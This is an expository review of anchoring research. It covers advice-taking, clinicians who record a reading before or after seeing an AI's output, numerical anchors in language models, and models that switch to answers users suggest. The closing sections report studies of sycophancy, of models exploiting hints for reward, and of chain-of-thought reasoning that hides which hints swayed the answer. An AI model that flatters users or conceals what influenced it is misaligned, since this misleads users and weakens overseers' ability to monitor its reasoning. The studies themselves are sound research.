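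Their five preregistered studies, with 6,981 participants, also examined why people include their own view when asking for advice. Those who wanted to seem capable and hard-working were more likely to include it, and those who wanted to avoid influencing the adviser were less likely to. Including it made a better impression but also made the final decision less accurate, because the adviser's estimate then shared some of the asker's errors.

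Anchoring by the adviser and discounting by the asker make each other worse. Suppose the two have independent errors of variance 1, and each gives the other's number a weight of 0.3. If the asker reveals an estimate, 30 per cent of the advice is the asker's own view. The adviser's independent judgment then makes up only 0.3 × 0.7 = 21 per cent of the asker's final answer. The error variance of that answer is 0.67, compared with 0.58 if the asker had not revealed the estimate.

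People who follow the advice to think first seem more likely to reveal their own answer when they ask for advice. In two further preregistered studies with 2,109 participants, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, found that people who had engaged more deeply with a decision were more likely to anchor their adviser. Their explanation is that thinking about a question brings one's own answer to mind more readily, and people tend to say what is on their mind. A first reviewer who has thought carefully about a case may therefore make the second reviewer's judgment less independent.

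An asker can think first and still leave the adviser free to judge. Gaskel (2025), in *Brain power*, suggests saying, "I've thought about this, but I don't want to influence your answer." This shows effort without revealing the asker's answer, so it may satisfy the wish to make a good impression. In an organisation, a form could record the asker's answer and hide it until the adviser has recorded theirs.

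Such a record also helps the adviser. If an adviser recommends 8 weeks and the asker settles on 8, the advice may have changed the asker's mind or only matched the asker's first estimate. Rader (2015), in *Misjudging our Influence on Others*, found that advisers judged their influence less accurately when they did not know the other person's first opinion. They generally did not notice that they needed this information unless prompted to think about why it mattered.

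## Clinicians who record a reading before seeing the AI's

Clinics can also have readers record their own assessment before seeing a computer program's, in the hope of protecting them from errors like those in the mammogram experiment. There, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists who had not recorded a reading first.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eight recorded provisional answers before seeing the AI's (the assess-first group), and 11 saw the AI's answers from the start (the disclosure-first group). Both groups had a median of nine years' experience.

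The AI gave each finding a confidence score and flagged those that scored 60 per cent or more. The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had reported it. They deliberately included many images on which the panel had disagreed, so some of the reference answers are debatable.

### Lower agreement, whether or not the AI was right

Final answers matched the AI's on 89 per cent of findings in the assess-first group and 91 per cent in the disclosure-first group. The gap looks small partly because only 7 per cent of the findings were present, so both groups mostly agreed with the AI that a finding was absent. When the AI flagged a finding, the assess-first group reported it 65 per cent of the time and the disclosure-first group 71 per cent. That difference was significant only by the researchers' lenient standard (p = 0.07).

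Better evidence comes from findings close to the 60 per cent threshold. The disclosure-first group reported 48 per cent of findings that scored just above it and 20 per cent of those just below, a difference of 28 points. In the assess-first group the figures were 40 and 25 per cent, a difference of 15 points. That group made nearly all its choices before any flag appeared, so most of its 15-point difference must come from the X-rays. The extra 13 points in the disclosure-first group are probably due to the flag. Since the screen also showed the confidence score, the flag added little information, and much of its effect was probably anchoring in the strict sense.

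The order made little difference for findings that need immediate medical care. The assess-first group reported 65 per cent of those the AI flagged, against 67 per cent in the disclosure-first group. For other flagged findings, the figures were 65 and 76 per cent. Radiologists may have examined the urgent findings more carefully, but the researchers only thought of comparing urgent findings with others after seeing the results.

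Fogliato and colleagues checked whether the lower agreement was useful by looking at findings on which radiologists rarely disagree, where the panel's verdict is most reliable. Each finding is either present or absent, so a reader who agrees with a wrong AI is also wrong.

| AI's answer | Agreement, assess-first | Agreement, disclosure-first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 94% | 96% |
| Wrong | 34% | 38% |

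Recording a reading first lowered agreement with the AI in both rows. It prevented about 4 errors for every 100 wrong AI answers and caused about 2 for every 100 correct ones. It would therefore reduce total errors only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. This AI was wrong on 6 per cent of all findings, so recording first would prevent two or three errors in 1,000 findings and add about 19. These figures are rough because the percentages are rounded and the difference for wrong answers could easily be due to chance.

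The added errors were mostly false alarms. When the AI was right, the assess-first group wrongly reported 6 per cent of absent findings, compared with 4 per cent in the disclosure-first group. But it missed 8 per cent of the findings that were present, compared with 11 per cent in the disclosure-first group. If that difference in misses is real, a clinic more concerned about missed disease than needless follow-up might still prefer to have readers record their own reading first.

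Overall accuracy was 90 per cent in the assess-first group, 91 in the disclosure-first group and 94 for the AI alone. The experiment was too small to detect a one-point difference between the groups.

### Few revisions and fewer second opinions

After seeing the AI's answers, the assess-first group changed only 70 of its 10,560 answers, or about 5 per cent of those on which a radiologist and the AI had disagreed. This looks like an extreme case of egocentric discounting. Most of these readers were in effect working without the AI, so they avoided its errors but gained little from its greater accuracy.

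Recording first may also have made radiologists less likely to question themselves. They could mark any finding on which they would want a colleague's opinion. The assess-first group marked 6 per cent of the findings they reported that the AI had not flagged, and the disclosure-first group marked 11 per cent. For findings that need immediate care, the figures were 9 and 22 per cent. Disagreement with a more accurate program is a good reason to ask a colleague, so the disclosure-first group seems to have used the AI more sensibly. But radiologists rarely marked findings this way, and some never did, so the estimates are imprecise.

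The assess-first order did not take noticeably longer. The median time per image was 139 seconds, compared with 152 in the disclosure-first group, though individual speeds varied widely. Yet the assess-first group was more likely to feel that the AI slowed them down, and found it useful for 17 per cent of images, compared with 36 per cent in the disclosure-first group.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, found a similar reluctance to revise among eight radiologists looking for prostate cancer on MRI scans. After recording a diagnosis, each disagreed with the AI on about 23 of 75 cases and changed their answer in 20 per cent of those. They mostly kept their own answers, though these were right only 44 per cent of the time. The AI was right in the other 56 per cent, since the only options were cancer or no cancer.

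At least a month later, the same radiologists saw the AI's answer from the start. They agreed with it 78.4 per cent of the time, up from 75.5 per cent when they had recorded their own reading first. On the 50 cases that appeared in both rounds, their accuracy was 66 per cent when they recorded a reading first, 65 per cent when they did not, and 62.5 per cent without the AI. The order may not explain the small rise in agreement, because the later round also included new cases and began with feedback on how each radiologist and the AI had performed.

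### When seeing the AI first improved accuracy

*Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) found that doctors were more accurate when they saw the AI's answer first than when they recorded their own reading first. Its two experiments used simulated AIs with a fixed error rate. In one, 12 radiologists read 240 knee scans, half in each order, with an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. For half the scans in each order, a heat map showed which parts of the image had supposedly influenced the AI's answer most.

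| Knee scans | Assess-first | Disclosure-first |
|---|---|---|
| No heat map, less specialised radiologists | 84% | 81% |
| No heat map, more specialised radiologists | 85% | 85% |
| Heat map, less specialised radiologists | 73% | 83% |
| Heat map, more specialised radiologists | 80% | 86% |

Radiologists did significantly better overall when they saw the AI's reading before recording their own, but recording first did harm only on scans with heat maps. Cabitza and colleagues suggest that heat maps make an AI more persuasive even when it is wrong, but that doesn't explain why heat maps hurt only when radiologists had already recorded an answer. Each radiologist read different scans in each condition, so harder scans may explain part of the gap.

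The other experiment found a much larger effect. Forty-four cardiology residents and specialists diagnosed 20 electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, with an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. Residents who recorded their own diagnosis first were right 45 per cent of the time before seeing the AI's and 63 per cent afterwards. Residents who saw the AI's diagnosis from the start were right 83 per cent of the time. Specialists who recorded their own first improved from 66 to 68 per cent, while those who saw the AI's from the start were right 82 per cent of the time.

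Those 83 per cent are surprisingly high. If the residents' own errors and the AI's were independent, at least one of the two would be right on

1 − (0.55 × 0.30) ≈ 83.5 per cent

of the recordings. The disclosure-first residents would therefore have had to pick the right answer almost every time they and the AI differed. Perhaps the AI's diagnosis, even when wrong, helped them to notice features they would have missed. They may also just have been better readers, because the experiment never measured how well the disclosure-first group did alone.

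Cabitza and colleagues conjecture that doctors who have committed to a diagnosis may cling to it when the AI disagrees. They also suggest that the AI's answer may replace a doctor's own quick first impression, leaving the doctor free to examine that answer critically. They still advise hospitals to have doctors record their own reading first when an AI is new, and again from time to time. Otherwise a hospital can't tell what the AI is changing, or whether its doctors are losing skill.

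### A language model that anchored on the doctor

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared physicians who consulted a language model before assessing a case with those who consulted it afterwards. Seventy American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each case they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. The model, GPT-4, was instructed to analyse the case independently, then compare its view with the physician's.

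The 27 physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 85 per cent on average. The 43 who answered first scored 82 per cent after seeing it, up from 75 per cent with only conventional resources such as medical websites. Some of that rise may come from a second look at the case. The two groups differed by 3.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the physicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

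These physicians were far more willing to revise than the veterinary radiologists. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the model's analysis, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Eleven of the 12 falls were by one point out of four.

Assess-first physicians pasted their own answers into the model along with the case, and the model often repeated them despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48 per cent of assess-first cases, but only 3 per cent of disclosure-first ones. Many assess-first physicians therefore saw their own views repeated, which may help to explain their lower scores on the final diagnosis and next steps. A system could avoid this by giving the model only the case until it has finished its own analysis.

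### People who judged well and then gave way

Recording a good answer doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will keep it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), members of the public read witness statements and judged whether defendants were guilty. A fictitious AI contradicted the statements in a third of the cases. In an experiment with 150 people and one such case, 66 per cent of those who judged before seeing the AI's wrong assessment were accurate, compared with 37 per cent of those who saw it first.

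That comparison shows the harm of seeing a wrong assessment, but testing the assess-first order requires comparing people's decisions after the AI's assessment appeared. At that stage, accuracy in the assess-first group had fallen from 66 to 43 per cent, compared with 34 per cent in the disclosure-first group, and the difference was not significant. Few people in either group adopted the AI's verdict outright, but many ended up with neither its answer nor the right one, since they could choose a "medium" probability of guilt, which counted as inaccurate.

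A larger experiment with 260 people and three wrong assessments gave the same result. After seeing the assessments, 31 per cent of the assess-first group and 30 per cent of the disclosure-first group got all three cases right.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Readers | Effect of assessing first on agreement with the AI | Effect on final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | 19 veterinary radiologists | Lower | No clear change |
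| Chen and colleagues | 8 radiologists | Slightly lower | No clear change |
| Cabitza and colleagues, knee scans | 12 radiologists | No comparison | Lower, but only with heat maps |
| Cabitza and colleagues, heart recordings | 44 cardiology doctors | No comparison | Much lower |
| Everett and colleagues | 70 physicians | No direct comparison | No clear change overall |
| Agudo and colleagues | 410 members of the public | No clear change when the AI was wrong | No clear change when the AI was wrong |

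None of these studies found that assessing first made final answers clearly more accurate. Assessing first did help people guess ages in experiments by Rader and colleagues, but the advice in those experiments was sometimes extreme.

An order that makes readers follow the AI more will improve their accuracy if the AI is usually right when it disagrees with them. This was true in the veterinary radiology study and the language-model trial, where the AI alone did better than the unaided clinicians. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the specialists who read heart recordings were almost as accurate as their AI and still scored 14 points higher when they saw its answer first.

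Whether the screen keeps a reader's first answer by default also matters. Every study let readers revise their answers, but revising came more naturally on some screens than on others. The veterinary radiologists' own answers stayed in place unless they went back and changed them. Everett and colleagues required physicians to either revise or keep each response. Agudo and colleagues asked people to confirm or modify the AI's assessment, so the AI's answer became the starting point even for people who had just recorded their own. This difference may explain why the public deferred to the AI while the radiologists hardly changed their answers.

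The effort of a first reading could make clinicians worse or better at judging the AI's answer. Someone who has just settled 33 findings on an X-ray is reluctant to reopen them, and Fogliato and colleagues suspect that this interruption made the AI easier to disregard. But a careful first reading also gives the clinician good reasons to reject a wrong answer. The studies did not vary how much work went into the first reading, so we can't tell from them whether clinicians kept their answers out of stubbornness or justified confidence.

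Clinicians who know they can see an AI's answer right afterward may take less care over their own. Their first answers would then be worse than those from a truly blind review, and any improvement after seeing the AI would look too large. A comparison group that never expected an AI's answer could test this. *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) separates the two readings by one to two weeks, which should reduce the temptation to wait for the AI. Its 32 clinicians sorted patients with possible throat disease into seven categories, then saw the same cases again with their first answer and the AI's assessment. All of them recorded their own answer first, so the study can't show whether doing so helps.

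Another solution is to let someone else settle the disagreement. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes a breast-screening programme in which two radiologists finish their readings before the AI's result counts. If neither sees a reason to recall a woman but the AI flags her images, an arbitrator decides. This process found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, with few extra recalls. The programme can therefore gain from the AI without relying on readers to change their minds. But the arbitrator can still be anchored, and the programme has to pay for the extra review.

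### How jurors judge a radiologist who reads twice

A clinic may want a recorded first reading for legal reasons even if it doesn't improve diagnosis. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a study in which Bernstein and colleagues (2026) asked 282 people to act as jurors in a hypothetical malpractice case. In the case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan that an AI had correctly flagged as abnormal. The patient then received a drug that worsened the bleeding, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

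Some jurors learned that the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and others that the radiologist had read it twice, both before and after. According to the abstract of *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7 per cent) sided with the patient after one reading, and 74 of 140 (52.9 per cent) did so after two. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that the figure for two readings was close to that for a radiologist who had used no AI.

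The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, and made it twice in the double-reading version. Jurors may have thought that a second look showed more care, or that an opinion formed without the AI deserved more respect. The experiment can't separate these reasons, because the radiologist who recorded a reading first also looked at the scan one more time. A third version, in which the radiologist read the scan twice with the AI's result visible, would have helped to separate them.

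In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein presents the choice as a trade-off between longer reading times and lower legal risk. Grayson Baird, another of the researchers, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with an AI, because a patient's lawyer can use the disagreement against them if they turn out to be wrong. If a recorded first reading offers some protection, radiologists may feel freer to reject the AI's flags, including correct ones.

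The experiment covered only a radiologist who rejected the AI's correct diagnosis. Jurors might be much less forgiving of a radiologist who recorded the right diagnosis and then abandoned it for the AI's wrong one, since the record would show that the radiologist was right at first.

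## Numerical anchors in language models

GPT-4 repeated many of the physicians' diagnoses in the trial by Everett and colleagues, but a physician's diagnosis is some evidence of the correct one. To test language models with an anchor that isn't evidence, researchers have adapted the wheel-of-fortune test, which uses a random number. They put a sentence such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question, then compare the model's answers with those it gives after a different number or no number.

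The simplest method is to ask a question many times and compare the answers. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* asked five models a pricing question, 20 times under each of two conditions. The anchoring index was 13 per cent for GPT-4o and 6 per cent for GPT-4.5. The other three models gave the same answer every time.

However, an anchor can affect a model without changing its answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. If an anchor lowers the probability of the top answer from 90 to 60 per cent, a model that always picks the most likely answer will still give it. Many researchers therefore measure the probabilities directly, which usually requires an open model that they can run themselves.

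### Six small models and 101 possible answers

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, tested six open models for anchoring. One prompt said that a spinner had stopped at 65, asked whether the percentage of Asian countries in the UN was higher or lower than 65, and then asked for a guess. Another prompt used 10 instead of 65. For each prompt, Valencia-Clavijo recorded the probability of every whole-number answer from 0% to 100%, rescaled these 101 probabilities to add up to one, and used them to calculate the model's average estimate.

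The models answered five questions about groups of UN members. Each question appeared once with the anchors 10 and 65 and once with another pair 55 apart, such as 35 and 90. The higher anchor produced the higher estimate in 58 of the 60 comparisons. The table gives each model's average shift in percentage points and a sensitivity score that Valencia-Clavijo devised.

| Model | Shift with 10 and 65 | Shift with other pairs | Sensitivity score |
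|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 24 | 24 | 9.83 |
| Falcon-RW-1B | 21 | 22 | 1.32 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15 | 30 | 4.60 |
| GPT-2 | 11 | 10 | 2.89 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 8 | 7 | −1.95 |
| Phi-2 | 6 | 5 | 5.89 |

Valencia-Clavijo reports a typical shift of 7.17 points, compared with 20 in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. But the 7.17 figure is based on the difference between a model's median high-anchor estimate and its median low-anchor estimate across five questions, and the two medians can come from different questions. If we instead compare the high-anchor and low-anchor estimates for each question, the midpoint of the six models' average shifts is about 13 points. That is an index of 0.24, compared with 0.36 for the people who watched the wheel.

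These small, old models had learned very little about the UN. South America has 12 of its 193 members, or 6 per cent, yet the models' estimates ranged from 23 to 61 per cent even after the low anchor. The results are therefore weak evidence about current assistants, which have learned far more.

Some of the shift may also be copying. Language models often repeat what is already in the prompt, and the number appeared there twice. A model that put 20 per cent of its probability on the exact anchor, and left the rest unchanged, would show a shift of 11 points from copying alone. The average can't be used to tell this apart from a general drift towards the anchor. There was also no version without a number, so the results don't show which anchor had more effect.

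### Crediting the parts of the prompt

Valencia-Clavijo also measured how much the number contributed to the probabilities, using the *Banzhaf value*, a method from voting theory. The prompt has four parts: the opening scene, the comparison, the request for a guess and the number. The other three parts can each be present or absent, which makes eight combinations. For each combination, the method takes the difference between an answer's log-probability with the number and without it. The number's contribution is the average of those eight differences.

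For Gemma-2B and the South American question, the credit was higher with 65 than with 10 by an amount equivalent to multiplying probabilities by 11.5. This figure is an average over all 101 answers, so it shows that 65 made percentages in general more likely as a continuation, not that it favoured high percentages. A number that anchored the model by doubling the probability of "65%" and halving that of "10%" would get no net credit from those two answers.

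This explains how GPT-Neo-125M's estimates could rise with the anchor on every question while the credit assigned to the number fell in eight of ten comparisons. It also makes the sensitivity score hard to interpret, because the score combines credit with the shift in estimates. The shifts are a better guide to anchoring than the score, which ranks Phi-2 second even though that model had the smallest shifts.

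### Relevant and irrelevant numbers

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, compared two kinds of anchor in 11 models. For 60 questions, the model first said whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number, such as 2,500 for the number of fjords in Norway, and then gave its own estimate. For 40 others, the number came from an irrelevant source such as a slot machine. The researchers usually asked each version of a question 100 times.

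They called a question anchored if the difference was statistically significant and large enough. For comparison questions, large enough meant an anchoring index above 0.4. For questions with irrelevant numbers, it meant that answers changed by more than 20 per cent on average.

| Model | Anchored by a comparison | Anchored by an irrelevant number |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 48% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 29% |
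| GPT-4o | 37% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33% | 5% |

The stronger models largely ignored the number from the slot machine, but their answers still moved toward the numbers in many of the comparison questions. That may be partly reasonable, since someone who asks whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords might have a reason to mention 2,500. The smallest models were, if anything, more affected by the irrelevant numbers. However, the measure for irrelevant numbers counts changes in either direction, so a model whose answers vary from one attempt to the next can look more anchored than it is.

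The two columns also involve different questions and cut-offs, so they can't show exactly how much relevance matters. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) reports that AnchorBench (Borjigin and colleagues, 2026) also separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones. Jhang's own design gives a model the same number for the same question, presented either as the output of a random-number generator or as a figure from a reliable source. The difference between the two anchoring indices measures how much the source matters.

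DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which reason at length before answering, were anchored on the fewest questions in Huang and colleagues' test. They were also among the most capable models, so reasoning may not explain the difference. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) varied the amount of reasoning directly and found that more did not reduce anchoring. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring slightly on all five test questions, but five questions are too few to be confident in this result.

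Other remedies were no more dependable. Huang and colleagues gave two smaller models useful background knowledge, which raised the share of anchored questions from 35 to 51 per cent in one model and made no difference in the other. They also asked the models to set a standard for their answers and then rethink them, which lowered the share from 35 to 25 per cent in the first model but again made no difference in the second.

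### Where the anchor acts inside the network

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) looked for the parts of a network that carry an anchor's effect. They made 100 questions from the Open Anchoring Quest multiple-choice and put a sentence about a slot machine before each one. The sentence contained a low or high number as the anchor, or a string of Xs in the control version. The nine answer options included the correct answer and both anchors.

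In both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, low anchors lowered the average estimate and high anchors raised it. The gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor estimates was about a third of the range of options in the tuned Qwen model, but less than a tenth in both Llama models. The effect also depended on the format. With two options instead of nine, the tuned Qwen model's estimate fell with the low anchor and rose with the high anchor on only 2 per cent of questions.

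To find the pathways, the researchers treated each network as a set of components joined by connections. They scored each connection by how much its activity changed when the anchor appeared and how much that change favored the anchor option over the correct one. They then ran the control prompt, left the highest-scoring connections unchanged, and overwrote all the others with activity from the anchored prompt. If the correct option keeps its original lead over the anchor option, the chosen connections matter.

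In the base Qwen model, 5 per cent of connections were enough to preserve 92 per cent of the difference between the control and low-anchor prompts, and almost all of the difference between the control and high-anchor prompts. Random sets of the same size preserved none. In the tuned Llama model, 41 per cent of connections preserved 86 per cent of the low-anchor difference, so the low anchor's effect was spread over a larger share of connections.

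Low and high anchors seem to act through many of the same connections in a model. About two thirds of the top connections were the same for both, and connections chosen for one worked almost as well for the other. Instruction tuning had a larger effect on which connections mattered. When the researchers used the tuned Qwen model's top 5 per cent of connections in the base model, the share preserved for low anchors fell from 92 to 29 per cent. A fix that blocked anchoring in one version of a model might therefore need retesting after further training.

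The important connections began mostly in earlier layers in Llama, but in middle and later layers in Qwen. Huang and colleagues had concluded that anchoring is "shallow" because words related to the anchor affected the answer only before the middle layers. They restored the network's internal activity piece by piece to see which parts changed the answer, but only in one Llama model on ten questions. Their conclusion fits the newer results for Llama but not for Qwen.

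Shalankin (2026) found that numbers embedded in an image biased the quality ratings given by six models that read images. Their effect was 2.5 times as large as that of severely degrading the image. Two of the models combined the number with the picture in their first two layers, while three others did so only partly or not at all.

None of this work has found a general "anchoring circuit". Owusu and colleagues traced the competition between the correct option and the anchor option, which is only part of the effect. When the tuned Llama model was given high anchors, changes in that competition correlated only weakly (0.18) with shifts in the model's average estimate.

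### Confidence protects wrong answers too

Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, found that a model's confidence predicted its resistance to an irrelevant number, but its accuracy did not. They asked six Llama and Qwen models 50 questions with nine possible answers each. They measured confidence as the probability of the model's most likely answer when the prompt had no number, and accuracy as the distance of its average estimate from the truth.

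Susceptibility was measured as the share of probability that the anchor shifted from some answers to others. An increase of one standard deviation in confidence reduced this share by about 4 percentage points. Accuracy made no significant difference once confidence was accounted for. The anchor therefore shifted a model that was sure of a wrong answer about as little as one sure of the right answer, and it shifted an accurate but unsure model more. The main results held in an expanded test of 99 questions.

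Some of this protection is arithmetic. Suppose an anchor triples the odds of answer A against answer B. A model that gave B a probability of 50 per cent would drop to 25 per cent, while one that gave B 95 per cent would drop only to 86 per cent. The anchor may therefore shift a confident model's odds as much as an uncertain model's, even though the confident model's probability changes less.

The link between confidence and resistance was stronger in models with further training than in base models, but base models also showed it when the researchers analysed each separately. High anchors had more effect than low ones. In the instruction-tuned models, low anchors lowered the average estimate on only 50 to 64 per cent of questions, so some of the measured susceptibility was general disruption rather than a pull towards the anchor.

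Confidence could still help identify answers that an anchor is likely to change. It is a much weaker indicator of which answers are right, and a good correction may be no more likely than a bad number to change a confident model's answer.

### Do models just repeat the textbook experiment?

Descriptions of Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment are common in language models' training data, so a model given the same setup might reproduce the published result from those descriptions. For this reason, Valencia-Clavijo tested the original question about African countries but left it out of the totals.

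Most of the models showed little sign of repeating the published medians, which were 25 per cent after an anchor of 10 and 45 per cent after an anchor of 65. Gemma-2B came closest, with 26 and 52 per cent. Llama-2-7B went from 0.1 to 63 per cent, a much larger shift than on most of the new questions, so familiarity with the famous question may have affected its answers. Falcon-RW-1B and GPT-2 shifted less on the famous question than they did on average on the new ones with the same anchors.

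Changing the countries and the numbers doesn't fully answer the objection, because a spinner followed by a question about the UN still resembles the original experiment. Huang and colleagues went further by using new questions and checking that models did not already know the answers. But DeepSeek-R1, one of the models tested, drafted many of those questions.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, addressed the problem most directly, using the open model gpt-oss-120B. Some prompts described the experiment as a study of anchoring, while others presented it as a routine estimation task. Bose asked about both real facts and invented commodities, the latter designed to overlap as little as possible with likely training data. Telling the model that the study was about anchoring did not produce anchoring. The anchoring index was zero for the real facts and close to 1 for the invented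 quantities, the reverse of what we would expect from a model reciting a textbook result.

A model that has memorised the answer to a question is less likely to anchor, so the familiar questions may understate how strongly a model follows a number when it hasn't learned the answer. The invented questions make it unlikely that the model is reciting a memorised experiment, but they leave it unclear whether the anchoring is an error. Bose accepts that following the number could be rational for an invented commodity, since the model has no other information to use.

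Jhang's 50 main questions concern real quantities, and 20 of them are newly written. The anchors are one and a half times the true value and two thirds of it, and each question also appears without an anchor. When the prompt attributes the anchor to an unrelated random generator, the model's answer should not depend on it. Anchors may have no effect on a model that can already give the exact answer, so the test is most informative on quantities that the model can only estimate roughly.

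## Language models given a suggested answer

Multiple-choice questions with known answers give a clearer test than rough estimates, because a model either switches to a suggested wrong option or it doesn't. A researcher first asks each question without a suggestion, then asks it again with a remark such as "I think the answer is B, but I'm not sure", where B is wrong, and counts how often the model switches to the suggested option.

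Some of those switches would happen anyway, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. Subtracting them gives the effect of the remark:

effect of the suggestion = share switching to B with the remark − share switching to B when asked again without it.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly. If it then switches to B on 18 of them after the user's remark, and on 3 when asked again without it, the remark accounts for about 15 harmful flips. Models can also change many answers without the remark. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations with the user's remark deleted, and Claude Haiku 4.5 still changed up to 26 per cent of its answers on the longer arithmetic problems.

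*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) counts a flip only when the model switches to the suggested option. If the user suggests B and the model moves from C to D, the suggestion has changed the answer without pulling the model towards B. The paper also measures how far a suggestion narrows the lead of the model's own answer, since a suggestion that cuts the odds in favour of that answer from 18 to 1 to 3 to 2 doesn't change it but makes it much easier to change.

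### Early experiments and the role of training

Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard collection. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes two of their methods. Some prompts attributed an answer to an authority, and others contained labelled examples in which the answer's position followed a pattern. Both influenced the models' answers, but their explanations mentioned neither.

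Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants on open questions instead of multiple choice. A user's wrong suggestion, followed by "but I'm really not sure", reduced accuracy by up to 27 per cent. Llama 2 lost the most and GPT-4 was the most robust. Another test showed sycophancy without an anchor. The user proposed no answer and just wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

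Sharma and colleagues suspected that assistants agree with users because of how developers train them. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, called a preference model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the assistant to produce responses that the preference model scores highly. If people prefer responses that agree with them, the assistant will learn to agree.

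To check this, the researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses with 23 features, and looked at which features predicted the response people preferred. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed the chance that people would prefer a response by more than about 6 per cent, and people also favoured truthful responses.

The preference model used to train Claude 2 preferred a sycophantic response to a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. This comparison favoured the sycophantic responses, because they were the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts and the bare corrections gave no explanation. When a correction explained why the user was wrong, the preference model usually preferred it, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the sycophantic response 45 per cent of the time.

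Training on human preferences probably contributes to sycophancy, but it is not the only cause. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in the model before this stage of training began, and using the preference model to pick the best of several responses made the model less likely to adopt users' wrong answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that, in three sets of preference data, the responses people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but the largest differences often came where agreeing with the user was appropriate. This fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that approval-seeking explains little of models' deference on factual questions.

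### Whether the written reasoning mentions the hint

Many newer models write out their reasoning before answering. If this *chain of thought* recorded everything that influenced the answer, a reader could spot a review swayed by the suggested answer and discard it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 six kinds of hint. The hints were an opinion about the answer, a claim that the model had chosen the option before, a visual pattern marking the option, an answer key in the question's metadata, code from the grading system, and an answer obtained through unauthorised access. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 per cent of the time.

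According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), further training that rewarded models for their final answers made them disclose hints more often at first, but the improvement soon stopped. Young adds that models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward disclosed this less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young repeated the experiment in March 2026 on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong option. The models' average rates of switching to the hinted option ranged from 20 per cent of hinted questions (MiniMax-M2.5) to 45 per cent (Qwen3.5-27B). These rates slightly overstate the hints' influence, because Young asked each question only once without a hint and so could not subtract switches that would have happened without one.

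A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The share of switches where it did ranged from 40 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. This share also varied with the type of hint. The table leaves out the visual pattern, which caused only 186 switches.

| Hint | Switches, as a share of hinted questions | Switches where the reasoning acknowledged the hint |
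|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option before | 11% | 36% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 34% | 54% |
| Metadata gives it as the answer | 26% | 70% |
| The grading system expects it | 47% | 78% |
| It comes from a leaked answer key | 54% | 79% |

Models were least likely to acknowledge an expert's opinion or their own earlier answer, the two hints closest to ordinary review. A reader looking for signs of influence would therefore miss it more often when a model gives a second opinion than when it cheats.

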